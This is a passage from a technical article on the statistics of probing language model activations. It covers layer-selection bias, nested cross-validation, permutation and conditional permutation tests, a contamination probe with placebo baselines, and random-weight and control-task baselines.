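In brain imaging, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) called this error "double dipping". Typically, a researcher searches a scan for the places where activity differs most between two tasks, then uses the same measurements to report the size of the difference. The researcher chose those places partly because of noise, so the reported difference is too large. Searching a language model's layers for the highest AUC is a smaller version of the same search.

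### How much strict nesting matters

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) applies both remedies to one dataset and shows how different their results can be. Brzezinka trained probes on the activations of four Polish language models to tell whether a question is about one of 42 famous athletes or one of 42 invented ones. The first column below gives the best AUC over all layers. For the second, Brzezinka chose the layer on a random half of the names and measured the AUC on the other half, averaging over 200 splits. The last column gives the 95th percentile of the AUC over 1,000 runs with shuffled labels, with the best layer chosen separately in each run.

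| Model | Best layer | Layer chosen on other names | 95th percentile of shuffled maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.726 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.742 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.721 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.730 |

Choosing the layer on separate names lowered the AUC by only 0.006 to 0.014. Even that may overstate the inflation, because the best layer is harder to identify from half the names than from all of them. The shuffled maxima, by contrast, averaged around 0.65, or 0.15 above chance. Part of that excess comes from Brzezinka replacing any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, which raises the scores of useless layers.

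The inflation is small here because the signal is strong. The probes reach nearly their full AUC about a fifth of the way through each model, so many layers are almost equally good, and AUCs close to 1 vary little. The inflation in Vicidomini's result for common facts is probably small too. AUC on CounterFact was also highest at layer 16, which would be a surprising coincidence if that layer had come out best only by chance.

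Choosing the best of many layers can produce an apparent weak signal by chance. Brzezinka also tried to predict which of the famous athletes a model would describe wrongly. In one version of this test on the smallest model, with 23 athletes in one class and 19 in the other, the best layer had an AUC of 0.584. A single run with shuffled labels, also scored at its best layer, reached 0.677.

The bias also depends on the number and variety of the options. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which deals with chemical prediction models, notes that the bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. Three neighbouring layers would be such a case. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes the effect as drastic when researchers report the best result from ten types of classifier with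 several settings each.

Steps that use no labels usually do less harm. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short German chat message. The dataset has 300 messages in 61 groups. The probes use one fixed depth, two thirds of the way through each model, so there is no layer scan. Each probe standardises the activations, rotates them onto their principal components and fits a penalised logistic regression. Inner cross-validation sets the penalty strength.

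Laubrock fitted the standardisation and rotation once on each outer training fold, so the inner validation messages influenced both steps. A strictly nested version refits them inside every inner split. Laubrock reports performance as d′, which is √2 times the normal quantile of the AUC. Across the base and final versions of six models, strict nesting lowered d′ by 0.03 on average, with individual changes ranging from a drop of 0.20 to a gain of 0.12. The median probe has a d′ of 1.35, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.83. The average change would lower that AUC to about 0.825, the largest drop would lower it to 0.79, and the largest gain would raise it to 0.85.

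Neither version used the outer test messages in any step, so both estimates were fair, and the differences come from how the penalty was chosen. This comparison therefore can't show what happens when researchers choose a layer on the test data, but it shows that details like the penalty choice can change an individual result by more than the average suggests. The differences were too small to change how the probes compared with simple baselines. A word-frequency classifier, with a d′ of 1.73 (an AUC of about 0.89), still outperformed the typical probe on these messages.

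### Choices that no shuffle repeats

A permutation test accounts for a choice only if the code makes that choice again after each shuffle. This is often possible when researchers can list the options. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines four attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that had stood out when the researchers disabled parts of a model. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying. Shuffling the measure among the heads gave p = 0.0013. When the test also picked the most favourable of three measures and three cutoffs after each shuffle, p rose about tenfold to 0.0133, which is still significant.

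Other choices depend on how a researcher reacts to the results, such as rewriting the prompts that the probe got wrong, dropping a dataset where it did badly, or switching to a looser definition of "harmful". With shuffled labels, the probe would have made different errors and the researcher would have rewritten different prompts, but no program can reproduce those decisions. The p-value would be correct only if the researcher had planned the final analysis from the start.

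Vicidomini's full stops show how much a detail like this can matter. Without a full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the activations directly encode which word it is. Across six models, the full probe's average lead over the single direction was 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it. A researcher who had tried only the format without the full stop could have concluded that one direction captures nearly everything about truth. Vicidomini had a good reason for the full stop and reported both results, but a permutation test would have given a small p-value under either format.

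Brzezinka found a similar dependence in a second detector, which measures how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons. The detector first clips activations at the 99th percentile. Brzezinka tried four clipping levels on the smallest model, and this one gave the highest AUC. For one version of the detector, the AUC was 0.944, compared with 0.890 to 0.910 at the other three levels. The signal was present at all four levels, but the shuffled runs had used only the 99th percentile, the most favourable one.

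Pre-registration limits this freedom because researchers write down the data, labels, pipeline and criterion for success before they see the results. The shuffled runs can then include every choice that remains open. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tuned their rule on synthetic data, where they knew at which layer the signal began. In one test with strongly correlated layers, the signal began at layer 20. The three-layer rule put the start at layer 1, while the five-layer rule found the right layer. They settled on the five-layer rule before extracting any activations from the real model.

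Pre-registration also lets readers see when a prediction fails. Vicidomini predicted that two models with an unusual architecture would show the same pattern as the others, and reported that they did not. But pre-registering a poor choice doesn't improve it, and a vague plan still lets researchers make many of their choices after seeing the results.

An untouched test set also protects against undocumented choices. The researcher sets some examples aside at the start, makes every decision on the rest, and scores the reserved examples once. The resulting AUC is a fair estimate no matter how many analyses came before it. The disadvantage is the loss of data. With 90 of 450 prompts reserved, 45 in each class, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of 0.061, so a probe has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. If the researcher looks at the result, changes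 the probe and tests again, the reserved prompts become part of the search. They also have to be set aside before anyone edits the dataset, because removing confusing prompts before the split makes the test set as artificially easy as the training set.

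## A contamination probe that removes simple cues inside the permutation test

A probe that relies only on a prompt's length or topic can pass a label permutation test. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to correct for such cues within the test. Braun's probe is meant to detect benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The same method applies to a harm or deception probe, with harmful and harmless prompts, or deceptive and honest responses, replacing the two sets of benchmark items.

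### Excess over the nuisance features

Braun compares suspect items, which may have been in the model's training data, with reference items that probably were not. At each layer, Braun fits a ridge probe to separate the two sets. This is a linear probe fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1, with a penalty λ on the squared weights. Its inputs are the activations at the last token before the answer. Activations from the answer itself might reflect how well the model can predict it, so a probe that used them could confuse easy items with memorised ones. Braun measures performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sets, using out-of-fold scores.

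Braun fits the same kind of probe to four blocks of nuisance features, which describe an item without using anything the model computed about it:

- the average of the item's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer
- TF-IDF weights for sequences of three to five characters
- the numbers of tokens and characters, the shares of digits and punctuation, the variety of the vocabulary and the average word length
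- how predictable the text is to a second language model that has not trained on the items.

The excess separability of a layer is the probe's balanced accuracy minus that of a classifier trained on the nuisance features, a strong text baseline. Braun found that shuffling labels is not a safe way to test this excess. In simulations with no contamination, a test of the largest excess over all layers, at a nominal 5% level, gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features, 53% with 400 and 98.8% with 1,200. With more features to fit, the nuisance classifier's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which raised the excess on the real labels. The excess on shuffled labels did not rise to match, because shuffling pushes both classifiers to chance.

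### A contrast between layers

Braun solves this by testing how accuracy changes with depth. Each layer gets a weight w, the weights add up to zero, and the statistic is the weighted sum of the layers' accuracies. With three layers and weights of −1, 0 and +1, for example, the statistic is the accuracy at layer 3 minus the accuracy at layer 1. Subtracting the same nuisance accuracy from every layer does not change the statistic, so the size of the nuisance classifier no longer matters. But a contamination signal that is equally strong at every layer also cancels out.

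Simple cues can also become easier or harder to read with depth. When Braun made them 50% stronger over the depth of a simulated model, the contrast gave false positives 71.7% of the time. The final version therefore subtracts a placebo baseline:

T = Σ w × (accuracy at the layer − placebo accuracy at the layer).

Braun gets the placebo accuracies by dividing spare reference items into two groups that differ in a surface feature such as length. None of these items should be in the training data, so a probe that separates the groups must be using surface differences. Braun chooses the division whose accuracy on the embeddings is closest to that of the real comparison. In the simulation with growing cues, this lowered the false positive rate to 5%. The placebo needs as many items as the real comparison. In one simulator, using half as many raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

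The nuisance features listed above are therefore used only to check whether the comparison is fair, not to compute the final statistic. Braun requires that no one could tell suspect items from reference items by their text better than chance, and gives no verdict when the nuisance classifier can.

### Results on real models

Braun first ran six audits on two models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Two audits used WikiMIA, which compares older Wikipedia text with text written after the models' training data ended. The nuisance features separated the older text from the newer text with an accuracy of about 0.86, so Braun gave no verdict. The other four audits compared training and validation text from the Pile. In these four, the nuisance accuracy was between 0.490 and 0.521, and the p-values were between 0.94 and 1.00.

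All four p-values are above 0.94. Valid p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect, so this is unusual, even allowing for the use of the same texts with both models. Braun takes the four results as a sign that the method does not raise false alarms, but the placebo may be subtracting too much, in which case it could also hide real contamination.

A stronger check used a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Oren and colleagues, who had added a random subset of a benchmark's questions to its training data. Random assignment makes the questions included and those left out comparable.

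| Copies in training data | Text the probe read | Nuisance accuracy | p with the placebo fixed | p with placebo uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.515 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.508 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.514 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

A correction for simple cues has its own sampling error, and a permutation test that holds the correction fixed leaves that error out. This made the p-value in the third row too small. Braun's shuffles held the placebo baseline fixed, although it depends on a random division of the reference items. Across eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled statistics. Including both sources of variation makes the null distribution √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65, times as wide and raises the p-value from 0.0075, which would survive a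 correction for four tests (4 × 0.0075 = 0.03), to 0.0745. There are two other reasons to doubt that the third row is a detection. The 50-copy model should give a stronger signal than the 7-copy one, and the statistic changes sign when the probe reads only the question.

### One matrix in place of thousands of refits

Braun chose ridge regression over logistic regression because it makes refitting after each shuffle almost free. Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row per prompt, and y the vector of labels. A ridge probe fitted to all the prompts gives them the scores Hy, where

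H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H depends on the activations and the penalty but not on the labels. The out-of-fold scores have the same property. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (Treder, 2018) derives them with a matrix identity, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

1. Fit the probe without fold F, and call its scores for that fold s.
2. Put the fold back, but with s in place of its true labels. The probe from step 1 fits these new examples perfectly, so they add nothing to its squared error. It was already the best fit to the other prompts, so it is also the best fit to the enlarged set.
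3. H therefore gives the scores of this probe from the enlarged set of labels. For the prompts in F, this means s = H_FR y_R + H_FF s, where R is the rest of the prompts and the subscripts pick out the rows and columns of H.
4. Solving for s gives s = (I − H_FF)⁻¹ H_FR y_R.

Treder's equivalent formula uses the ordinary fitted scores ŷ = Hy:

s = y_F − (I − H_FF)⁻¹(y_F − ŷ_F).

Suppose a probe reads one activation and has no intercept, λ = 5, and the labels are 1 for unsafe prompts and −1 for safe ones. Fold A has an unsafe prompt with activation 2 and a safe one with activation −1. Fold B has an unsafe prompt with activation 1 and a safe one with activation −2. The weight fitted to all four prompts is (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/(10 + 5) = 0.4, so the fitted scores in fold A are 0.8 and −0.4. Subtracting these scores from the labels gives errors of 0.2 and −0.6. The matrix (I − H_FF)⁻¹ has rows (1.4,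 −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.1), and multiplying it by these errors gives out-of-fold errors of 0.4 and −0.7. The out-of-fold scores are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and −1 + 0.7 = −0.3. Fitting the probe on fold B alone gives a weight of 3/(5 + 5) = 0.3 and the same two scores for fold A.

Doing this for both folds gives a matrix M of fixed numbers, and the out-of-fold scores are My for any labels y.

| Prompt scored | Label of A1 | Label of A2 | Label of B1 | Label of B2 |
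|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (activation 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| A2 (activation −1) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| B1 (activation 1) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (activation −2) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mean that no prompt's score depends on a label from its own fold. If a shuffle swaps the labels in fold B, the scores in fold A become −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the same scores that retraining the probe would give.

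With 450 prompts, each shuffle takes about 200,000 multiplications instead of five fits with 4,096 activations each. For 1,000 items per set and 2,048 activations, Braun needed 6.5 seconds to build the matrix and 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. Treder measured speedups of up to 10,000 times, depending on the ratio of features to examples.

The shortcut requires everything except the labels to stay fixed. If a researcher uses the labels to choose λ, they have to repeat the choice after each shuffle. The folds must also stay the same, but if the researcher balanced them on the real labels, shuffling can upset that balance. Shuffling labels only within each fold preserves it. Rescaling the activations separately in each training set changes the effect of the penalty, so Treder's formula no longer holds. Braun rescales them this way and therefore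 builds M one fold at a time, which works because the rescaling doesn't use the labels.

For logistic regression, step 2 of the argument still works if predicted probabilities replace the held-out labels, but step 3 fails because the probabilities are not a fixed matrix times the labels. The usual algorithm solves a series of weighted least-squares problems in which a prompt with predicted probability p has weight p(1 − p). Those probabilities depend on the labels, so every shuffle leads to a different matrix. The shortcut does work for a difference-of-means probe, which is linear in the labels as long as each fold keeps the same number of prompts from each class.

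### Permutation and the bootstrap

Braun also tried a bootstrap that resampled items without refitting the probe. In simulations without contamination, it gave false positives 3.0% to 8.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for the permutation test.

The bootstrap captures only the variation due to the choice of test items. The probe's weights also depend on which items were in the training folds, so another sample would have produced a different probe with a different accuracy. A permutation test that refits the probe includes both kinds of variation, because each shuffle trains and tests a new probe. Multiplying M by the shuffled labels is fast and still refits the probe for each shuffle.

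Braun used only 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting. With 60 datasets, an estimated rate near 5% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the 8.7% could be partly due to chance. The argument for refitting is more convincing than these figures.

### How a length detector passes

Suppose a dataset has 100 short prompts, 20 of them unsafe, and 100 long prompts, 80 of them unsafe. A probe that detects only whether a prompt is long has an AUC of 0.80. Shuffling all 200 labels spreads the unsafe ones evenly over short and long prompts, so the shuffled AUCs average 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The real AUC is more than eight standard deviations above that average, so the probe easily passes the permutation test.

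Shuffling the labels broke both their link with the activations and their link with length, so the null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of both. A small p-value is evidence against this hypothesis, but the link with length alone is enough to make it false. In Braun's simulations, the two sets of items differed in a surface feature but not in contamination, and a test of raw probe accuracy gave a false positive every time.

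Braun also shuffles labels freely, which is justified when the text gives no clue to the label. Random assignment to the training data guarantees this. Harm labels cannot meet that condition because they depend on what the prompt says. The relevant null hypothesis is conditional independence, meaning that among prompts with the same length, topic or other nuisance variable, the labels are independent of the activations.

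This hypothesis is harder to test. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if the nuisance is continuous, a test that controls false positives for every possible distribution can't detect any real effect more often than it raises false alarms. Every useful test therefore has to assume something about how the nuisance relates to the labels or the activations. If the nuisance has only a few distinct values, a researcher can avoid this problem by testing within each value and combining the results.

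### Shuffling within strata

The simplest method is to shuffle labels only among prompts with the same value of the nuisance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this the local permutation test. In the example with 200 prompts, every shuffle leaves 20 unsafe labels among the short prompts and 80 among the long ones. The length detector has an AUC of exactly 0.80 each time, so its p-value is 1. A probe that also detects harm among prompts of the same length would score higher on the real labels than on most of the shuffled ones. The matrix M also works for these shuffles.

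The method assumes that labels are exchangeable within each stratum. For token counts, the researcher has to group similar lengths into bins, and a longer prompt may still be more likely to be unsafe than a shorter one in the same bin. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer prompts to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies bins chosen after seeing the nuisance values but not the labels or activations. For example, a researcher can sort the prompts by length, pair neighbours and randomly swap the labels within each pair. The paper shows that even bins this small lose at most a constant factor in power if the data's distribution changes smoothly with the nuisance. An earlier rule used about n^(2/5) bins, which would be 11 or 12 bins for 450 prompts.

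If the nuisance nearly determines the label, shuffling can change very few labels. When every prompt has a 95% chance of having the label its length suggests, only about 21 of the 225 pairs contain one unsafe and one safe prompt, and the test depends entirely on those pairs. In XSTest, each prompt type has a single label, so shuffling within types would change nothing and every probe would have a p-value of 1. This is correct, because no test on those prompts alone can separate recognising harm from recognising types.

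Strata also become useless when there are many nuisances. Hardly any two prompts have the same length, topic and word counts, so most would be alone in their stratum. Stratifying on fewer nuisances solves this, but then a probe that relies on an omitted nuisance can pass the test.

### Residualising the activations

A researcher can also remove the nuisance from the activations instead of restricting the shuffles. In each training set, they regress every activation on the nuisance, then use the fitted coefficients to subtract the predicted part from both the training and the held-out activations. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, removed the effect of name length from brain recordings this way.

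Shuffling labels freely after this step is valid if the remaining activations are independent of the nuisance. Linear regression often can't make them independent. If an activation rises with length and then levels off, subtracting a straight line leaves a curved pattern that a probe may still use to predict length. Even a perfect model of the average activation can leave information about the nuisance in the spread of the residuals. Shah and Peters give an example in which two variables are independent given a third, but both vary more when the third is far from zero. Their residuals are uncorrelated but still dependent.

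With nonlinear classifiers, residualising can add the information it is supposed to remove. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, trained a decision tree to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. As an extreme test, they used the label itself as the nuisance. Removing it should have left nothing to predict, but the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features to remove any information, the AUC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The regression had shifted the features by slightly different amounts in the two classes, and the tree could detect the difference. With milder nuisances, they found signs of leakage in 5 of 10 datasets. Logistic regression got worse after the removal, as it should, so a linear probe is at less risk than a tree or a neural network.

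If length nearly determines the label, residualising instead removes too much. The part of each activation that length predicts then includes most of the difference between unsafe and safe prompts, whatever caused it. A probe that detects harm would lose much of its signal and might look useless.

Residualising the labels as well makes the test rely less on the regression. Shah and Peters multiply the two sets of residuals and test whether the average product is zero. This works if both regressions are reasonably accurate, because their errors are multiplied together. Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, show that free shuffling can calibrate such a test in large samples, even though it breaks the link with the nuisance. The researcher has to divide the statistic by its estimated standard error, recomputing that error after every shuffle.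 Their theory assumes independent observations, so it suits the scores of a probe trained on separate data better than out-of-fold scores, which depend on one another's labels.

### Drawing labels that respect the nuisance

Conditional tests replace equally likely shuffles with shuffles that preserve the relation between labels and nuisance features. They require a model of the probability e that a prompt is unsafe given its nuisance features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès et al., 2016) introduced the conditional randomisation test, which repeatedly draws a new label for each prompt with this probability and recomputes the statistic. If the model is right and the activations add no information about the labels beyond the nuisance features, the real labels are one more draw from the same distribution, so the usual formula gives a valid p-value. The method's main computational burden is the number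 of statistics, but for a ridge probe each one takes a single multiplication by M.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, keep the original labels and permute them with unequal probabilities. Their algorithm repeatedly pairs the examples at random and decides whether to swap each pair. For an unsafe prompt i and a safe prompt j, the odds of a swap are

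[e_j/(1 − e_j)] / [e_i/(1 − e_i)].

If both prompts have the same e, their labels are as likely to be swapped as kept. If length gives the unsafe prompt an e of 0.8 and the safe one an e of 0.2, the odds of a swap are 0.25/4, or 1 to 16, so the labels usually stay where they are. Unlike strata, this method can handle a continuous nuisance or many nuisances at once, provided the model of e is good. The method uses only ratios of odds, so an error that multiplies every prompt's odds by the same factor doesn't affect it, though the same error would affect the conditional randomisation test.

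Other errors in e can produce false positives. If the model leaves out topic, the shuffles break the link between topic and label, and a probe that detects topic can pass. Berrett and colleagues prove that the false positive rate exceeds its intended level by at most the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of all the labels together. This guarantee is weak unless the model is very accurate. Suppose the true e is 0.51 for half of 450 prompts and 0.49 for the other half. By their approximation, a model that assigns 0.50 to all of them allows an excess of up to about 0.21. With true values of 0.55 and 0.45, the same calculation gives no useful limit. These are worst cases, and the excess may be much smaller for an ordinary statistic.

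Estimating e well takes many labelled prompts, though they don't need activations. Berrett and colleagues suggest using a large separate dataset, but the nuisance must relate to the label in the same way there. That is doubtful for safety prompts, since word cues learned from one collection often fail on another. A flexible word-count model that estimates e from the same 450 labels can fit them almost perfectly, which puts every e near 0 or 1 and prevents nearly all swaps. Out-of-fold estimates reduce this problem but don't satisfy the theorem's condition that the model be independent of the labels under test.

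On a benchmark that word counts can solve, even a correct model puts most values of e near 0 or 1. The few plausible swaps then depend on very small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. For example, changing e from 0.01 to 0.001 makes a prompt's odds about ten times smaller. If the model overestimates how well words predict the labels, the test has little power. If it underestimates this, the probe can beat the shuffled labels just by picking up on the words.

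## Probes trained on networks with random weights

A researcher can also compare a probe with one trained on a network that has the same architecture and reads the same text, but has random weights and so has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test.

The title refers to a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent responses in 16 of 8,064 small regions. When they corrected for testing thousands of regions at once, the responses disappeared.

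Probes can likewise seem to find meaning in a network with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests removes the weakest of these results, but others are far above chance and remain significant after the correction.

### How the test works

1. Cross-validate the probe on the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the network random weights, run the same texts through it, and cross-validate a new probe on the resulting activations with the same labels.
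3. Repeat step 2 for B random networks and count the number b that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is again (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The revised experiments use 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. An earlier version used 20, for a minimum of 0.048. Two of the experiments use BERT, which has 12 layers. If the researcher multiplies each layer's p-value by 12 to correct for testing every layer, the minimum with 100 networks rises to about 0.12, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing the best layer of every network, as in the truth-direction study, avoids the need for this correction.

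The labels stay correct, so any link between words and labels remains. If a probe can pick up on that link from a random network's activations, its score is part of the null distribution. Random directions, as in the compliance study, instead keep the trained network's activations and randomise the probe.

The paper states that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation. More exactly, if the network under test is itself random, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A trained network's weights are not another random draw, so the null hypothesis, taken literally, is false. The test only checks whether the difference between trained and random weights shows up in the probe's score.

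All the networks are tested on the same texts, so the p-value doesn't account for the choice of texts. Suppose 100 random networks have accuracies around 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the trained network has an accuracy of 0.72. The trained network will almost certainly beat all the random ones, which gives p = 0.01. But with 1,000 texts, an accuracy near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the lead could easily disappear on a different set of 1,000 texts. A paired bootstrap over texts would measure this uncertainty.

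### Three experiments

The researchers used tenfold cross-validation in each experiment.

| Property | Network | Data | Probe input | Randomised part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 1,000 sentences from film reviews | Average over tokens | Whole network |
| Part of speech | BERT | 500 sentences | Single tokens | Whole network |
| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m | Names of places around the world | Average over the name's tokens | All blocks, but not the embeddings |

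Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on networks with random weights. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers, and a larger dataset might have made it significant.

In part-of-speech tagging, every token has a tag such as noun or verb, and the simple baseline always guesses the most common tag. Only probes on the middle layers scored noticeably higher than probes on the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over the baseline.

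**Places.** The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks reduced it to about 0.38 at the last layer. (The earlier version gives 0.12 for the embeddings alone, which doesn't fit its own finding that random blocks lowered the score to 0.38.) The trained network's last layers scored higher than the random blocks by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

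The paper describes this improvement of 25 standard deviations as slight. If the random networks' R² had a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, the gain would be only 0.05. Much of the information the probe uses at the last layer is therefore already in the embeddings.

The place experiment follows *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which used much larger Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For those models, there is better evidence that the probes detect more than the names. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probe scores with the scores of predictions made from the spelling of each name. For places in the United States and worldwide, spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the probes' R², and the probes explain 63% to 77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. For example, if spelling gives an R² of 0.50 and the probe 0.85, spelling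 accounts for 59% of the probe's score, and the probe explains 0.35 of the remaining 0.50, or 70%.

### Why random layers preserve words

A random network still gives each word its own vector, and that can be enough to classify text. Suppose each word v has a random embedding e_v of length 1 in d dimensions. For a text of T tokens in which word v occurs c_v times, the average embedding is

x = Σ (c_v/T) e_v.

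The inner product of two different random embeddings is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for BERT's 768 dimensions. The similarity of two texts' average embeddings is therefore roughly the similarity of their word counts. If two texts each have 20 different words and share one of them, the cosine similarity of their word counts is 0.05, and random embeddings add an error of about 0.036.

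A ridge probe's scores depend on the activations only through such inner products, because the matrix H from the contamination study can also be written as XXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. A ridge probe on random embeddings is therefore a noisy version of a word-count classifier. Much of the word-count information can also pass through random transformer blocks, because each block only adds to the vectors it receives.

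*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the kind of transformer behind chatbots has random weights, two different prompts have different last-token activations with probability 1. It also proves that training preserves this property. So in principle the activations keep all the information about the prompt, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read it.

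Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested the explanation on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. They trained classifiers to predict a neighbouring word from the activations at a given position. Untrained networks gave better predictions than every trained network, but the trained networks were better for part-of-speech tagging. The table below shows tagging accuracies for different amounts of labelled data. The word baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag.

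| Share of labelled sentences | Word baseline | Untrained network, first layer | Best layer of a trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network was only about three percentage points behind. With 1% of the data, it was 20 points behind and did worse than the word baseline. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a classifier with plenty of labels can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Safety probes often have only a few hundred labelled prompts, so a random network may be easy for them to beat. A probe that beats one still needs to be compared with TF-IDF.

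*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar evidence with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active. Common quality scores were often similar for trained and random networks. But the features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, did not become more complex in deeper layers.

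Probes sometimes score much lower on random networks than on trained ones. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that, averaged over 247 grammatical tasks, probes did significantly worse on a randomly initialised model. Scores can also vary widely between random networks, so a single one is a poor basis for comparison. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023), probes on random networks averaged 57.8% accuracy at classifying sentiment, but the best reached 76%.

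### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising the whole network also removes what the embeddings have learned, such as that "bomb" and "grenade" have related meanings. A probe on the trained network can then beat probes on the random networks using learned word meanings alone. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the blocks, as in the place experiment, tests whether the trained blocks add anything.

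The scale of the random weights also affects the results. Heap and colleagues tested random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and also the models' weights from before training. The matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a null that takes less compute, in which the trained network's activations are rotated at random. This doesn't work if the researcher refits a ridge probe after each rotation. Rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so every rotated score ties with the real one and the p-value is always 1. If the researcher keeps the original probe instead, rotating the activations is equivalent to choosing a random direction for the probe.

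### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the trained network and replaces the labels with random ones that follow a rule. In the part-of-speech version, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "bank" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

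On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words.

Control tasks can reveal differences that a comparison with a random network misses. Linear probes were almost as accurate on an untrained network with ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the untrained network (20.6, compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on word identity.

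Critics have questioned how well control tasks measure this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble natural language, in which a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for them only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74% on a control task, which made it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other results supported the opposite conclusion.

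Safety probes usually classify whole prompts. If no prompt occurs twice, giving each one a random label is the same as shuffling the labels, so a control task needs to assign random labels to something that repeats. On XSTest, a researcher could give each of the 18 prompt types a random label and use random folds. A probe could then do well only by recognising the types. If whole types were held out instead, no probe could learn their random labels.

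*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position as the repeating structure. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when the researchers insert it elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, like the stratified shuffles described earlier. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

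### What rejecting each null hypothesis supports

| Comparison | What a higher real score supports | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and labels are related | Words, length or topic |
| Random weights | Training made the labels easier for this probe to read | Learned word meanings, or another learned property that goes with the labels |
| Control task | The probe does more than memorise a label for each word or group | Cues that many words or groups have in common |

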